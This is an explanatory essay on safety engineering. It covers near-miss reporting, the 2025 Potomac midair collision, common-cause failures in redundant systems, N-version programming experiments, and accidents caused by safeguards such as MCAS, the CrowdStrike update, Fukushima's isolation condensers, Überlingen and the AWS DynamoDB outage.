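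Reporting also takes staff time away from other work. The review cites an estimate that filling in incident forms in the National Health Service took up the equivalent of 1,184 full-time employees. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a later comment on patient safety research, criticises hospitals for collecting too much data and doing too little with it. It suggests that staff may stop reporting when they see nothing happen as a result.

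A Los Angeles hospital has tried to make its reports more useful by having each ward concentrate on one problem. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, note that only 32 to 65 percent of hospital reports contain insights that anyone could act on. In their scheme, the nurses on a ward help to choose one type of medication error and learn to write more useful reports about it. Investigators look into the causes, and the nurses hear what will change. Small trials showed that wards could run the scheme. A larger trial, which assigned 20 nursing units at random to the scheme or to ordinary reporting, was still under way in June 2025. Because both groups file reports, even a good result would not show how much ordinary reporting achieves.

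### The collision over Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. The collision, over the Potomac River, killed all 64 people on the jet and the three in the helicopter. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

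The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a published path beside the river that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. Helicopters had to stay at or below 200 feet there. The National Transportation Safety Board calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet near the eastern bank could pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach. Controllers relied on helicopter crews to see the jets and keep clear of them.

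The board's preliminary report, in March 2025, described how often aircraft had come close. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and other commercial flights made 944,179 take-offs and landings at the airport. The data contained:

- 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically, or about 13 a day;
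- 85 occasions when they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically, or about two a month.

Reports and flight data going back to 2011 showed that, at least once a month, a helicopter came close enough to an airliner to trigger a resolution advisory, an automated cockpit instruction for avoiding a collision. In over half of those cases, the helicopter may have been above its permitted height.

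The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already had access to this information. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, appeared in February 2026. The board's statement of probable cause, quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, lists the placement of a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, the FAA's "failure to regularly review and evaluate helicopter routes and available data", and its failure to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. People had also warned the FAA repeatedly, and it did not act on their warnings, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*.

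In 1974 United's warning never reached the airline whose crew needed it. By 2025 American aviation had confidential reports, named reports, flight data and computers that could search all of them. Those records included many close approaches between helicopters and jets at this airport, but nobody had both the job of checking how often they happened and the authority to move the route.

Before the accident, anyone who drew the helicopter route and the approach on the same chart could have seen that a small error in height would use up the whole 75-foot gap between them. The count of 15,214 close passes was harder to interpret. A busy airport next to a helicopter route will always produce some, and the number is less alarming if most of them involved crews who could see each other in good weather. Without similar counts from other airports, an analyst could not have known whether Washington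 was unusual.

The absence of a collision was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. If 85 very close passes produce no collisions, and each pass carries the same independent risk, that risk could be as high as 3.5 percent at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. At about 26 passes a year, that would mean nearly one collision a year. The airport's longer record shows that the true risk was lower. Still, three years without a collision was too short a period to tell a safe route from a dangerous one, and each uneventful pass made it easier to believe that the crews' eyesight was enough to prevent a collision.

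The FAA closed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport in March 2025, within weeks of the preliminary report's publication. It already had the data to justify the closure but needed a reason to look at it.

### Do near misses lose their value in very safe systems?

René Amalberti, a French physician and safety researcher, argued in 2001 that reporting brings diminishing returns as an industry becomes safer. He was writing about systems such as airlines and European railways, where the rate of disasters approaches one in ten million events. He reasoned that engineers in such systems have already removed the failures that can cause a disaster alone or in pairs, so the remaining accidents come from unusual combinations of small events, none of which would have looked serious by itself.

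If Amalberti is right, a database of near misses describes accidents that existing safeguards can already prevent. The next disaster might combine a slightly unclear message, a late runway change and a tired engineer, each of which appears in thousands of reports of flights that landed safely. More reports would not show which combination is dangerous. Amalberti wanted such industries to keep their existing methods, which prevent the old accidents from recurring, but he doubted that extending those methods would make the industries any safer.

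The Washington collision counts against the strong version of this argument. Commercial flying in the United States was about as safe as any transport has ever been, yet the next major accident was of a familiar type, on a route where near misses of that type happened every month. An industry can be safe on average and still be much less safe in some places. Near misses still help predict accidents in those places, if somebody counts them by place and type rather than as a national total.

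Airline investigators offer a different reply, which is that they use near misses mainly to discover things the airline didn't know, rather than as statistics. Those Carl Macrae studied for his book *Close Calls* look for problems such as a procedure that crews understand in two different ways. *Book Review* (Downer, 2017) describes the book as an account of how airlines draw crucial insights from near misses. One report can be enough to reveal such a problem, as the United crew's could have been in 1974.

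Amalberti's argument still holds for dangers with no such precedent, like the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid. Reporting works least well when the warning consists of several unremarkable facts held in different departments.

His reasoning also implies that near misses should be most useful where accidents are common and their causes simple, which describes hospitals better than airlines. Yet the evidence that reporting helps is weaker for hospitals. The most likely explanation is a difference in follow-up. A Danish regulator with a few thousand reports a year could trace a problem to one airport and run a campaign there. English hospitals and other services record more than 800,000 events in three months, and most of the people who report them never learn whether anything changed.

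## How can adding a backup make a technical system less reliable?

The obvious response to a near miss is to add another safeguard, such as the backup switch that a supervisor at Buncefield asked for. If two independent switches each fail once in 1,000 demands, they will fail together only once in a million. Making a single switch a thousand times more reliable would be far harder than adding a second.

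If a backup shares a weakness with the original, it still helps, but much less than this arithmetic implies. If it introduces a new hazard, it can make the system less reliable than it was before. A separate problem is that people may work less carefully when they know a backup exists.

### Failures that share a cause

Engineers usually estimate the effect of shared weaknesses with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen explain it in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, their lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The model applies to channels, each a complete set of equipment that can do the job, such as a sensor, its wiring and a valve. A fraction β (beta) of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable every channel at once, and the rest affect one channel at a time.

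If each of two channels fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is roughly:

((1 − β)p)² + βp

If p is 0.001 and β is 10 percent, the first term is 0.8 in a million and the second is 100 in a million, so the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands. That is a tenth of the failure rate of one channel, but a hundred times the rate of two independent ones. Adding a third identical channel reduces the first term to almost zero but leaves the second unchanged, so the failure rate falls only from 100.8 to 100.0 in a million.

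The result depends almost entirely on β, which is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. Engineers often estimate it from a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, gives values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves. An older checklist gives 0.1 percent for the best designs and 30 percent for the worst. Over that range, the same pair of switches would fail between 2 and 300 times in a million. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some of the IEC questions are ambiguous even to designers and that nobody has explained the scores.

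The model also underestimates the benefit of a third channel, because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. A Norwegian method called PDS assumes that a cause that disables two channels has a 50 percent chance of disabling the third, so adding a third channel halves the risk from shared causes. Another model treats shared causes as shocks, such as lightning strikes, that may leave some channels working. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, each shock has a 20 percent chance of disabling any given channel, and all three channels are out of action on about 4 demands in 10,000. The same assumptions give about 24 in 10,000 for a system with two channels. A third channel therefore helps against lightning but not against a design mistake that all three share.

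Engineers look for shared causes by checking what connects the channels. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) sorts these connections into functional, spatial and human ones. Two shut-offs on the petrol tank might draw power from the same cable, sit in the same flood-prone pit, or depend on the same contractor.

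### When the backup is itself a hazard

So far, the second channel has always made the system at least slightly safer. But an extra part can make a system less safe if it can itself cause an accident. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) illustrates this with aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also explode or start a fire that destroys the others and the aircraft.

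Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and each engine fails independently with probability 0.001 per flight. In 1 percent of failures, the engine bursts and destroys the aircraft. In the rest, it simply stops. These numbers are invented, and the table shows the expected losses per 100,000 flights:

| Engines | Losses from a burst | Losses because every engine stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
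| 1 | 1.0 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.0001 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | almost none | 4.0 |

The second engine makes the aircraft almost 50 times safer. The risk of every engine stopping is then so small that a third engine would prevent almost no losses, but it would add one more engine that can burst. As a rule of thumb, a third engine improves safety only if the chance that an engine fails on a flight is greater than the share of failures that are bursts. Here, an engine has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a flight and 1 percent of failures are bursts, so a third engine would not improve safety. If each engine failed once in 20 flights instead, a third would cut losses from about 345 to about 162 per 100,000 flights.

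Greater engine reliability therefore favours using fewer engines. Boeing used this kind of analysis for its 777 and concluded that two engines would carry a lower risk of serious accidents than three or more, according to a passage from Sagan in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. To illustrate the point vividly, Sagan assumes that 40 percent of engine failures disable all the other engines, though this figure is little guide to how real engines behave. With that share in the table above, 80 aircraft would be lost per 100,000 flights with two engines and 120 with three, the latter being more than with a single engine.

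*Redundancy Killers* (Yellman, 1998) distinguishes failures that cascade from one part to another from those in which an outside event, such as a flood, disables both. The two kinds need different remedies. A strong casing around each engine can stop a burst in one from damaging another, but it doesn't protect against contaminated fuel that reaches every engine.

### Missed trips and false trips

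Some backups cause trouble by acting when they shouldn't. A protective system "trips" when it shuts something down. It can fail to trip when it should, or trip unnecessarily, which is called a spurious actuation. The NRC's guide on common-cause failures counts both as failures.

How often each happens depends on how many channels have to agree. A one-out-of-two system trips if either channel signals danger, while a two-out-of-three system trips only if at least two do. In the table, each channel has a probability p, here 1 in 1,000, of missing a real danger. It also has a probability q, here 1 in 100, of getting stuck at "danger" during a month, and it then stays stuck until the monthly inspection. All failures are independent.

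| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false trip in a month |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | p = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in 100 |
| One-out-of-two | p² = 1 in 1,000,000 | 2q − q² = about 1 in 50 |
| Two-out-of-two | 2p − p² = about 1 in 500 | q² = 1 in 10,000 |
| Two-out-of-three | 3p² − 2p³ = about 1 in 330,000 | 3q² − 2q³ = about 1 in 3,400 |

Adding a second channel that can trip the system on its own makes missed dangers a thousand times rarer but doubles the number of false trips. If both channels must agree, false trips become rare but missed dangers double. Two-out-of-three voting greatly reduces both, so plants often install a third channel.

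Shared causes weaken these advantages too. If 10 percent of both kinds of failure have a shared cause, one-out-of-two and two-out-of-three voting each miss about 1 in 10,000 dangers under the beta-factor model. The chance of a false trip under two-out-of-three voting rises to about 1 in 800 a month. Under the PDS method's assumptions, two-out-of-three voting misses dangers about twice as often as one-out-of-two, because any of three pairs of channels can fail together. The device that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails once in 100,000 demands, the system will fail at least that often, however many channels it has.

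The right choice depends on the consequences of a false trip. Closing the petrol tank's shut-off needlessly usually delays a delivery, which favours one-out-of-two. A system that shuts down an aircraft's engines in flight should require much stronger agreement, because a false trip could be as deadly as the fire it was meant to prevent.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Voting between identical copies of a program protects little against mistakes in its code, because every copy makes the same mistake on the same input. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the abstract of a NASA study, contrasts this with hardware, where parts that wear out independently can make good backups. N-version programming tries to give software the same benefit by having several teams write programs separately from one specification. The programs run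 side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method works as well as simple arithmetic suggests only if the teams make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Every program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs. They compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

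Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software blog. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs.

The students had often made mistakes on the same parts of the problem. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which should be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students at both universities made these common mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

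Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students disputed the result. They blamed the "casual programming process" and too little testing, and said a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

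In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had published no statistical test of whether its programs failed together. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics ran such a test on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Better methods might still reduce shared mistakes, but the critics had no controlled experiment showing that they do.

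Another objection was that Knight and Leveson counted a three-program system as failing whenever two programs failed, even if their wrong answers differed. In that case the voter can detect the disagreement and withhold an answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that gives no answer when one is needed has failed. Each side is right about some systems. Swedish State Railways used pairs of separately written programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if a pair disagreed, which is safe because trains can stop. But an interceptor that waits for its programs to agree may act too late.

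On average, a single student's program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, at the rates Knight and Leveson published, the vote would have failed on only about 1. Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 17, but a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of roughly 40. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the method never works, and they warned that other problems might give different results.

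Forty years later, AI coding tools have made extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents built on models from several companies, using three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Over a million inputs, those 48 produced 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Having three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the possible groups of three never failed.

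Ron and colleagues used Knight and Leveson's specification almost unchanged, and trace most of the errors to weaknesses in it. Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the common faults they examined came from a defect in the specification. The disagreement matters because hiring different programmers or using different models cannot correct a mistake in the specification they all follow. According to Shape of Code, there is no known published study of how many common mistakes come from sharing a specification.

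### Recovery code that nobody tried

Backups also need something to detect a failure and respond to it, and this part may never run until an emergency. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied this problem in five widely used systems that spread data or computing work over many machines. These systems are designed to keep working when one machine fails, for example by having another take over.

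The researchers randomly sampled 198 serious user-reported failures. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users. In 44 of the 48, an initial fault produced an error that need not have been fatal. The software detected the error but responded wrongly, turning a small problem into a large one. Bad error handling played a part in only 25 percent of the non-catastrophic failures.

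Many of the mistakes were basic. In one system, code was supposed to shut down any machine running the wrong software version. The programmers had written it so broadly that it also reacted to other errors, and a brief glitch in a central computer shut down every storage machine in the cluster. In another case, the programmers had left a "TODO" note in place of the recovery instructions for a rare error. When that error occurred, jobs hung across a cluster of 4,000 machines, and a user had to connect to each machine to stop them.

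Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. They also wrote a program that searches for three common mistakes in such code. When they ran it on nine systems, developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the problems it found.

These figures do not show that the backups made the systems less reliable overall, because the sample includes only reported failures. As the researchers acknowledge, it leaves out the errors that the software handled correctly. A system with good backups should have few catastrophic failures, and most of those should involve backups that did not work. The study is stronger evidence that recovery code gets too little testing, which developers can fix fairly easily by causing errors on purpose and seeing what happens.

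### Do more safeguards make accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow made a broader argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which began with the accident at Three Mile Island. He argued that in some systems, parts interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. He called accidents in these systems "normal" because he thought the systems' structure made such accidents inevitable, even if rare. Another safety device adds parts and connections, which create more ways for small failures to combine.

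Doubling the number of parts from 10 to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. But most pairs in a real machine never affect each other, so counting parts is a poor measure of danger. The concrete wall around the petrol tank is a safeguard that adds hardly any interactions, while software that links the gauge, the alarm and the shut-off could add many. Perrow's theory is a good reason to ask what a new device will be connected to. The theory is less useful for deciding whether to install the device, because it gives no way to compare the accidents the device might cause with those it would prevent.

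Sagan's paper *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* applied similar reasoning to security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could increase the risk it was supposed to reduce. Hiring more guards raises the chance of hiring one who secretly helps attackers, just as adding engines raises the chance that one will burst. He also expected people to shirk when others share their job and to take more risks when they feel protected.

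*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including shared failures. Such a simulation can confirm that the reasoning is consistent, but its results depend on the assumed numbers. Neither study measured how often extra guards have made a real site less secure, so the evidence supports calculating the effect of extra guards before hiring them, rather than having fewer guards.

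Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic about what organisations can do. From the 1980s, they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, in work that became known as high-reliability theory. They found people doing dangerous, complicated work with surprisingly few serious accidents. On a carrier's deck, several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can call a halt. In the group's account, this overlap works because crews train constantly, talk to each other and let the person closest to a problem make decisions in an emergency.

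The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not follow a comparable group that used the same practices and had accidents anyway. Still, the carriers count against the view that overlapping safeguards usually backfire. Even Sagan partly conceded this for the American forces that handled nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In a passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he credits them with "more success than we should have reasonably expected", though he blames their remaining problems on the inherent limits of organisational safety.

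### Can anyone prove that backups are independent?

The sociologist John Downer argues that redundancy appeals to regulators partly because it lets engineers calculate levels of reliability that no test could demonstrate. Engineers test each channel separately and multiply the failure probabilities. This calculation is valid only if the channels fail independently, and in Downer's view no test can prove that they do, because someone has to judge in advance which similarities between them matter.

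To claim with 95 percent confidence that a pair of switches fails together no more than once in a million demands, an engineer would need to test the pair about three million times without a joint failure. With one test at each of the depot's 200 fillings a year, that would take 15,000 years. Testing the switches separately is much quicker, but it doesn't show whether they fail together.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that when the required failure rate is extremely low, experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. They also thought the subjective arguments for independence were too weak to justify taking it for granted.

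This objection is strong against a claim of one failure in a million or a billion, but much weaker against having a backup. A company can collect enough evidence to support a claim of one in 10,000, especially if it shares records with others. Nuclear organisations have pooled data on common-cause failures through an international project since 1994. An engineer who allows for shared failures can also misjudge what fraction will be shared and still be right that two channels are better than one.

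### How engineers make backups less alike

Engineers can also change the equipment so that its components share fewer failures. If β for the pair of switches falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the pair fails about once in 90,000 demands instead of once in 10,000. In the beta-factor model, a third identical switch adds almost no reliability, so the money would be better spent on making the second switch different from the first.

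Separation, which means putting the channels in different rooms with their own cables and power supplies, protects against local causes of failure such as fire or flooding. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a DC-10 airliner that lost all its hydraulics because its redundant lines ran through the same damaged part of the fuselage. Adding more lines along that route would not have prevented the loss.

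Diversity protects against design and manufacturing faults. A tank might have one shut-off that uses a float and another, from a different supplier, that measures pressure. The two shut-offs can still share a specification, so somebody also needs to check that both were built for the right job. Diversity also means that staff must learn two sets of instructions and stock two kinds of spare part. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid it because the added complexity can lead to mistakes during maintenance. They also recommend simpler designs, which are less likely to contain unnoticed connections.

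Regular testing limits how long a hidden fault can last. For a one-out-of-two system, their formula for the average chance of failing on demand is:

((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

λ (lambda) is how often a channel develops a hidden fault, and τ (tau) is the time between tests. Halving that time cuts the first term to a quarter and the second to half. Since shared causes usually account for most of the risk, testing twice as often roughly halves it, which is about the same reduction as adding a third identical channel under the PDS method. The formula assumes that tests find every fault and cause none, which was not true of the test lever on Buncefield's switch.

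Different technicians can test the two channels on different days, so that one person's mistake is less likely to disable both.

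## Which accidents did safety equipment cause, and how many does it prevent?

Investigators have traced several accidents and costly breakdowns to safety equipment. In some cases, the equipment broke or acted on false information. In others, it worked as designed but still caused trouble, or two safeguards interfered with each other.

### Safeguards that broke or acted wrongly

Fermi 1 was a nuclear reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. Late in its construction, engineers screwed six zirconium plates onto a cone below the core. If the sodium stopped flowing and the fuel melted, the cone would spread out the molten fuel to make another chain reaction less likely, and the plates would shield the cone from the heat, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*.

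Two of the plates came loose, and the sodium carried them upwards. On 5 October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a blockage cut the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies by about 97 percent, and both partly melted. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes the warnings that summer. In June the sodium leaving some assemblies had been 20 to 25 percent hotter than expected, and by August some readings were 40 to 47 percent above the rest. Staff had rearranged fuel assemblies to even out the temperatures, but had not found out why they differed.

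They took the first loose plate out in March 1968 and found the second that November. Costello (1969), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, judged the second plate more likely to have blocked the flow because of its broad flat surface. The plant fitted guards at the inlets of the vulnerable fuel assemblies. It did not replace the missing plates, because analysts had decided that a complete loss of flow was impossible. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) called the guards an improvement and accepted a restart.

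The Boeing 737 MAX had large engines mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered this by adjusting the tail to push the nose down, so that the aircraft would handle as certification rules required. Whether MCAS was a safeguard or just part of the flight controls is debatable, but its purpose was to keep pilots out of a dangerous situation.

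MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air aircraft in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high after a faulty repair. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators also blamed the design, the repair, missing information in the pilots' manuals, and how the crew handled the emergency.

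The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, the crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. They reported the near miss but left out important symptoms. Mechanics returned the aircraft to service without finding the bad sensor, and it crashed on its next flight.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. An internal FAA report prepared after the first crash found that Boeing's information was too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer to fully understand how MCAS worked. According to The Columbian, managers were still reviewing that report when the second aircraft crashed, and they never finished it because they considered it "overtaken by events".

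The FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots also had to train on it in a simulator. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that, during the retesting, Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA still had to improve how it analyses new technology in existing designs (Connecticut Public, 2021).

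CrowdStrike's security software watches computers for signs of an attack. The company sends out frequent small updates with patterns to look for, so that the software can catch new kinds of attack quickly. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed more than 8 million Windows computers and left them restarting over and over, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

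CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. A definitions file listed 21 inputs for the software to check, but the code supplied only 20. Earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. The July update required a particular value, so the software tried to read the missing input from memory. Because the software ran in the core of the operating system, this error crashed the whole computer.

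Several checks could have stopped the update:

- Tests of the new feature accepted any value for the 21st item, just as the early updates did.
- An automatic validator compared updates with the definitions file, so it too assumed that there would be 21 items.
- The code that read the items did not check how many it had received.
- The company did not release these updates in stages, which could have limited the crash to a small group of computers.

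The validator relied on the same mistaken assumption as the update it was checking, so it was not an independent check. CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of items, tested every field with specific values, and introduced staged releases. Customers can also choose when and where to install the updates.

### Safeguards that worked as designed

The LEAP-1B engines on the 737 MAX have a load reduction device. When a damaged fan becomes unbalanced, the device limits vibration that could damage the wing and further damage the engine. It can also release more than a quart of oil into the air system. Bird strikes set off the device on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023, out of Havana in March and New Orleans in December. Both aircraft filled with smoke, but nobody was hurt. On the New Orleans flight, the captain could hardly see past the first officer, according to The Spokesman-Review's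 *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue*.

The smoke over New Orleans cleared quickly when the first officer pulled the engine fire switch, which closed an air valve, according to AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX*. In *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* (June 2025), the NTSB urged the FAA to make sure pilots knew what to do and asked Boeing and the engine maker to finish software that would close the valve automatically.

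An FAA team had wanted to temporarily change take-off procedures for every 737 MAX to guard against the effects of an existing safeguard. Another team, which had the final say, refused because of a reasonable concern that the change could add to pilots' workload and create new hazards. In April 2026, however, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the deciding team had not answered all the concerns raised by the FAA's accident investigators. The manufacturers expected to finish the software in 2026, and airlines to install it across the fleet by mid-2028. As of January 2026, nobody had reported another activation.

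Some Airbus jets use a related engine with the same kind of device. EASA, the European aviation regulator, knew of no cases where the device had activated on these jets in service, although FlightGlobal reported that at least one airline was warning its pilots about a similar problem. The NTSB wants regulators to find out whether the Airbus engines carry the same risk.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the safeguard failed to protect a reactor that needed it. Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, tanks of water that could cool the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor ran through pipes in the tanks, condensed and flowed back down by gravity. Because the pipes left the containment building, a broken one could release radioactive steam outdoors. Detectors therefore closed valves on the pipes if they sensed a break. The designers also made the valves close if the detectors lost power, because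 a break could then go undetected.

After the earthquake on 11 March 2011, the condensers started automatically. Operators soon stopped them because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed, and then switched one of them on and off. It was off when the tsunami flooded the plant's electrical equipment. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, the loss of power then produced a false signal of a broken pipe, which closed the valves. The lights showing the valves' positions also went out. For hours managers believed that a condenser was cooling the reactor, but the core melted that night.

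The valves were only part of the accident. The plant had too little protection against a tsunami, its backup generators were in places that flooded, and the operators on duty had never used the condensers in a real emergency. Nobody knows the exact position of the valves inside the containment, so it is uncertain how much reopening the outer ones would have helped. In 2012 the American nuclear regulator ordered plants to acquire portable equipment for coping with a long loss of power.

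Engineers call equipment "fail-safe" if it moves to the safer position when it loses power, but the safer position for these valves depended on the accident. Staying open would have been better at Fukushima but worse after a pipe break.

### Safeguards that conflicted

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried collision-avoidance equipment that coordinates its instructions, so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. A Swiss air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the equipment instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

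The Boeing's crew obeyed the equipment, while the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. According to an appendix by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, one of the Tupolev's crew said, "It says 'climb'", and the captain replied, "He is guiding us down". Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) states that all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

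Investigators found that the immediate causes of the Überlingen collision were the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. They also faulted the Swiss air traffic company. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his telephone lines and part of his warning system. The rules on which instruction a pilot should obey were incomplete and partly contradictory. If both crews had relied only on the collision-avoidance equipment, or only on the controller, the aircraft would probably have missed each other.

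Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other in a similar incident in Japan. One crew had followed a controller's instruction to descend and ignored an alert to climb. A violent last-moment dive injured about 100 people. Japan's investigators published their recommendations to ICAO less than two weeks after the Überlingen collision.

ICAO changed its rules in 2003 to make clear that pilots must follow a collision-avoidance alert even if a controller tells them otherwise, but pilots do not always comply. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* describes how a business jet and an Airbus came very close near Fribourg in June 2011. The business jet's crew had again followed the controller rather than the alert.

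The same kind of conflict can happen between computers, with no person involved. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted many online services for more than 14 hours. It began in the software that maintains the addresses through which other computers reach DynamoDB, an AWS database. One program writes address plans, and three copies of a second program, which work independently for reliability, put them into effect.

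AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong:

1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, a second copy put a much newer plan into effect.
3. The first copy finally applied its old plan over the new one, relying on the check it had made earlier.
4. The second copy, clearing away outdated plans, deleted the old plan while it was in use.

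This removed every address for the database in that region and left the records in a state that none of the three copies could repair, so engineers had to restore them by hand. With only one copy, this race could not have happened, but there would have been no backup if that copy failed.

A second safeguard, automatic health checks, made the outage worse. The checks began to fail on working equipment because new servers had not yet received their network settings. The system then took that equipment out of service, which was a spurious actuation. Connections began to recover when engineers turned off the automatic removal. AWS said it would fix the race condition before restarting the address software, and limit how much equipment the health checks can remove at once.

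### What warning systems and air bags prevent

The TWA crash near Dulles in 1974 led the FAA to require ground-proximity warning equipment on large airliners by the end of 1975. The equipment measures the aircraft's height and how quickly the ground is approaching, and sounds an alarm if the crew needs to pull up. Between September 1971 and December 1974, at least five airliners flew into land or water in the United States while under their crews' control, killing more than 450 people. During the next 20 years, no such crash in the country killed nearly as many people as the least deadly of those five.

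The equipment was only partly responsible for the improvement. Controllers began receiving their own low-altitude warnings at about the same time, and the FAA clarified the radio wording that had confused the TWA crew. Two American airliners that had the equipment still hit mountains, in the Azores in 1989 and Colombia in 1995. Early versions measured the distance to the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. Newer ones compare the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain, and the FAA began requiring them in the 2000s.

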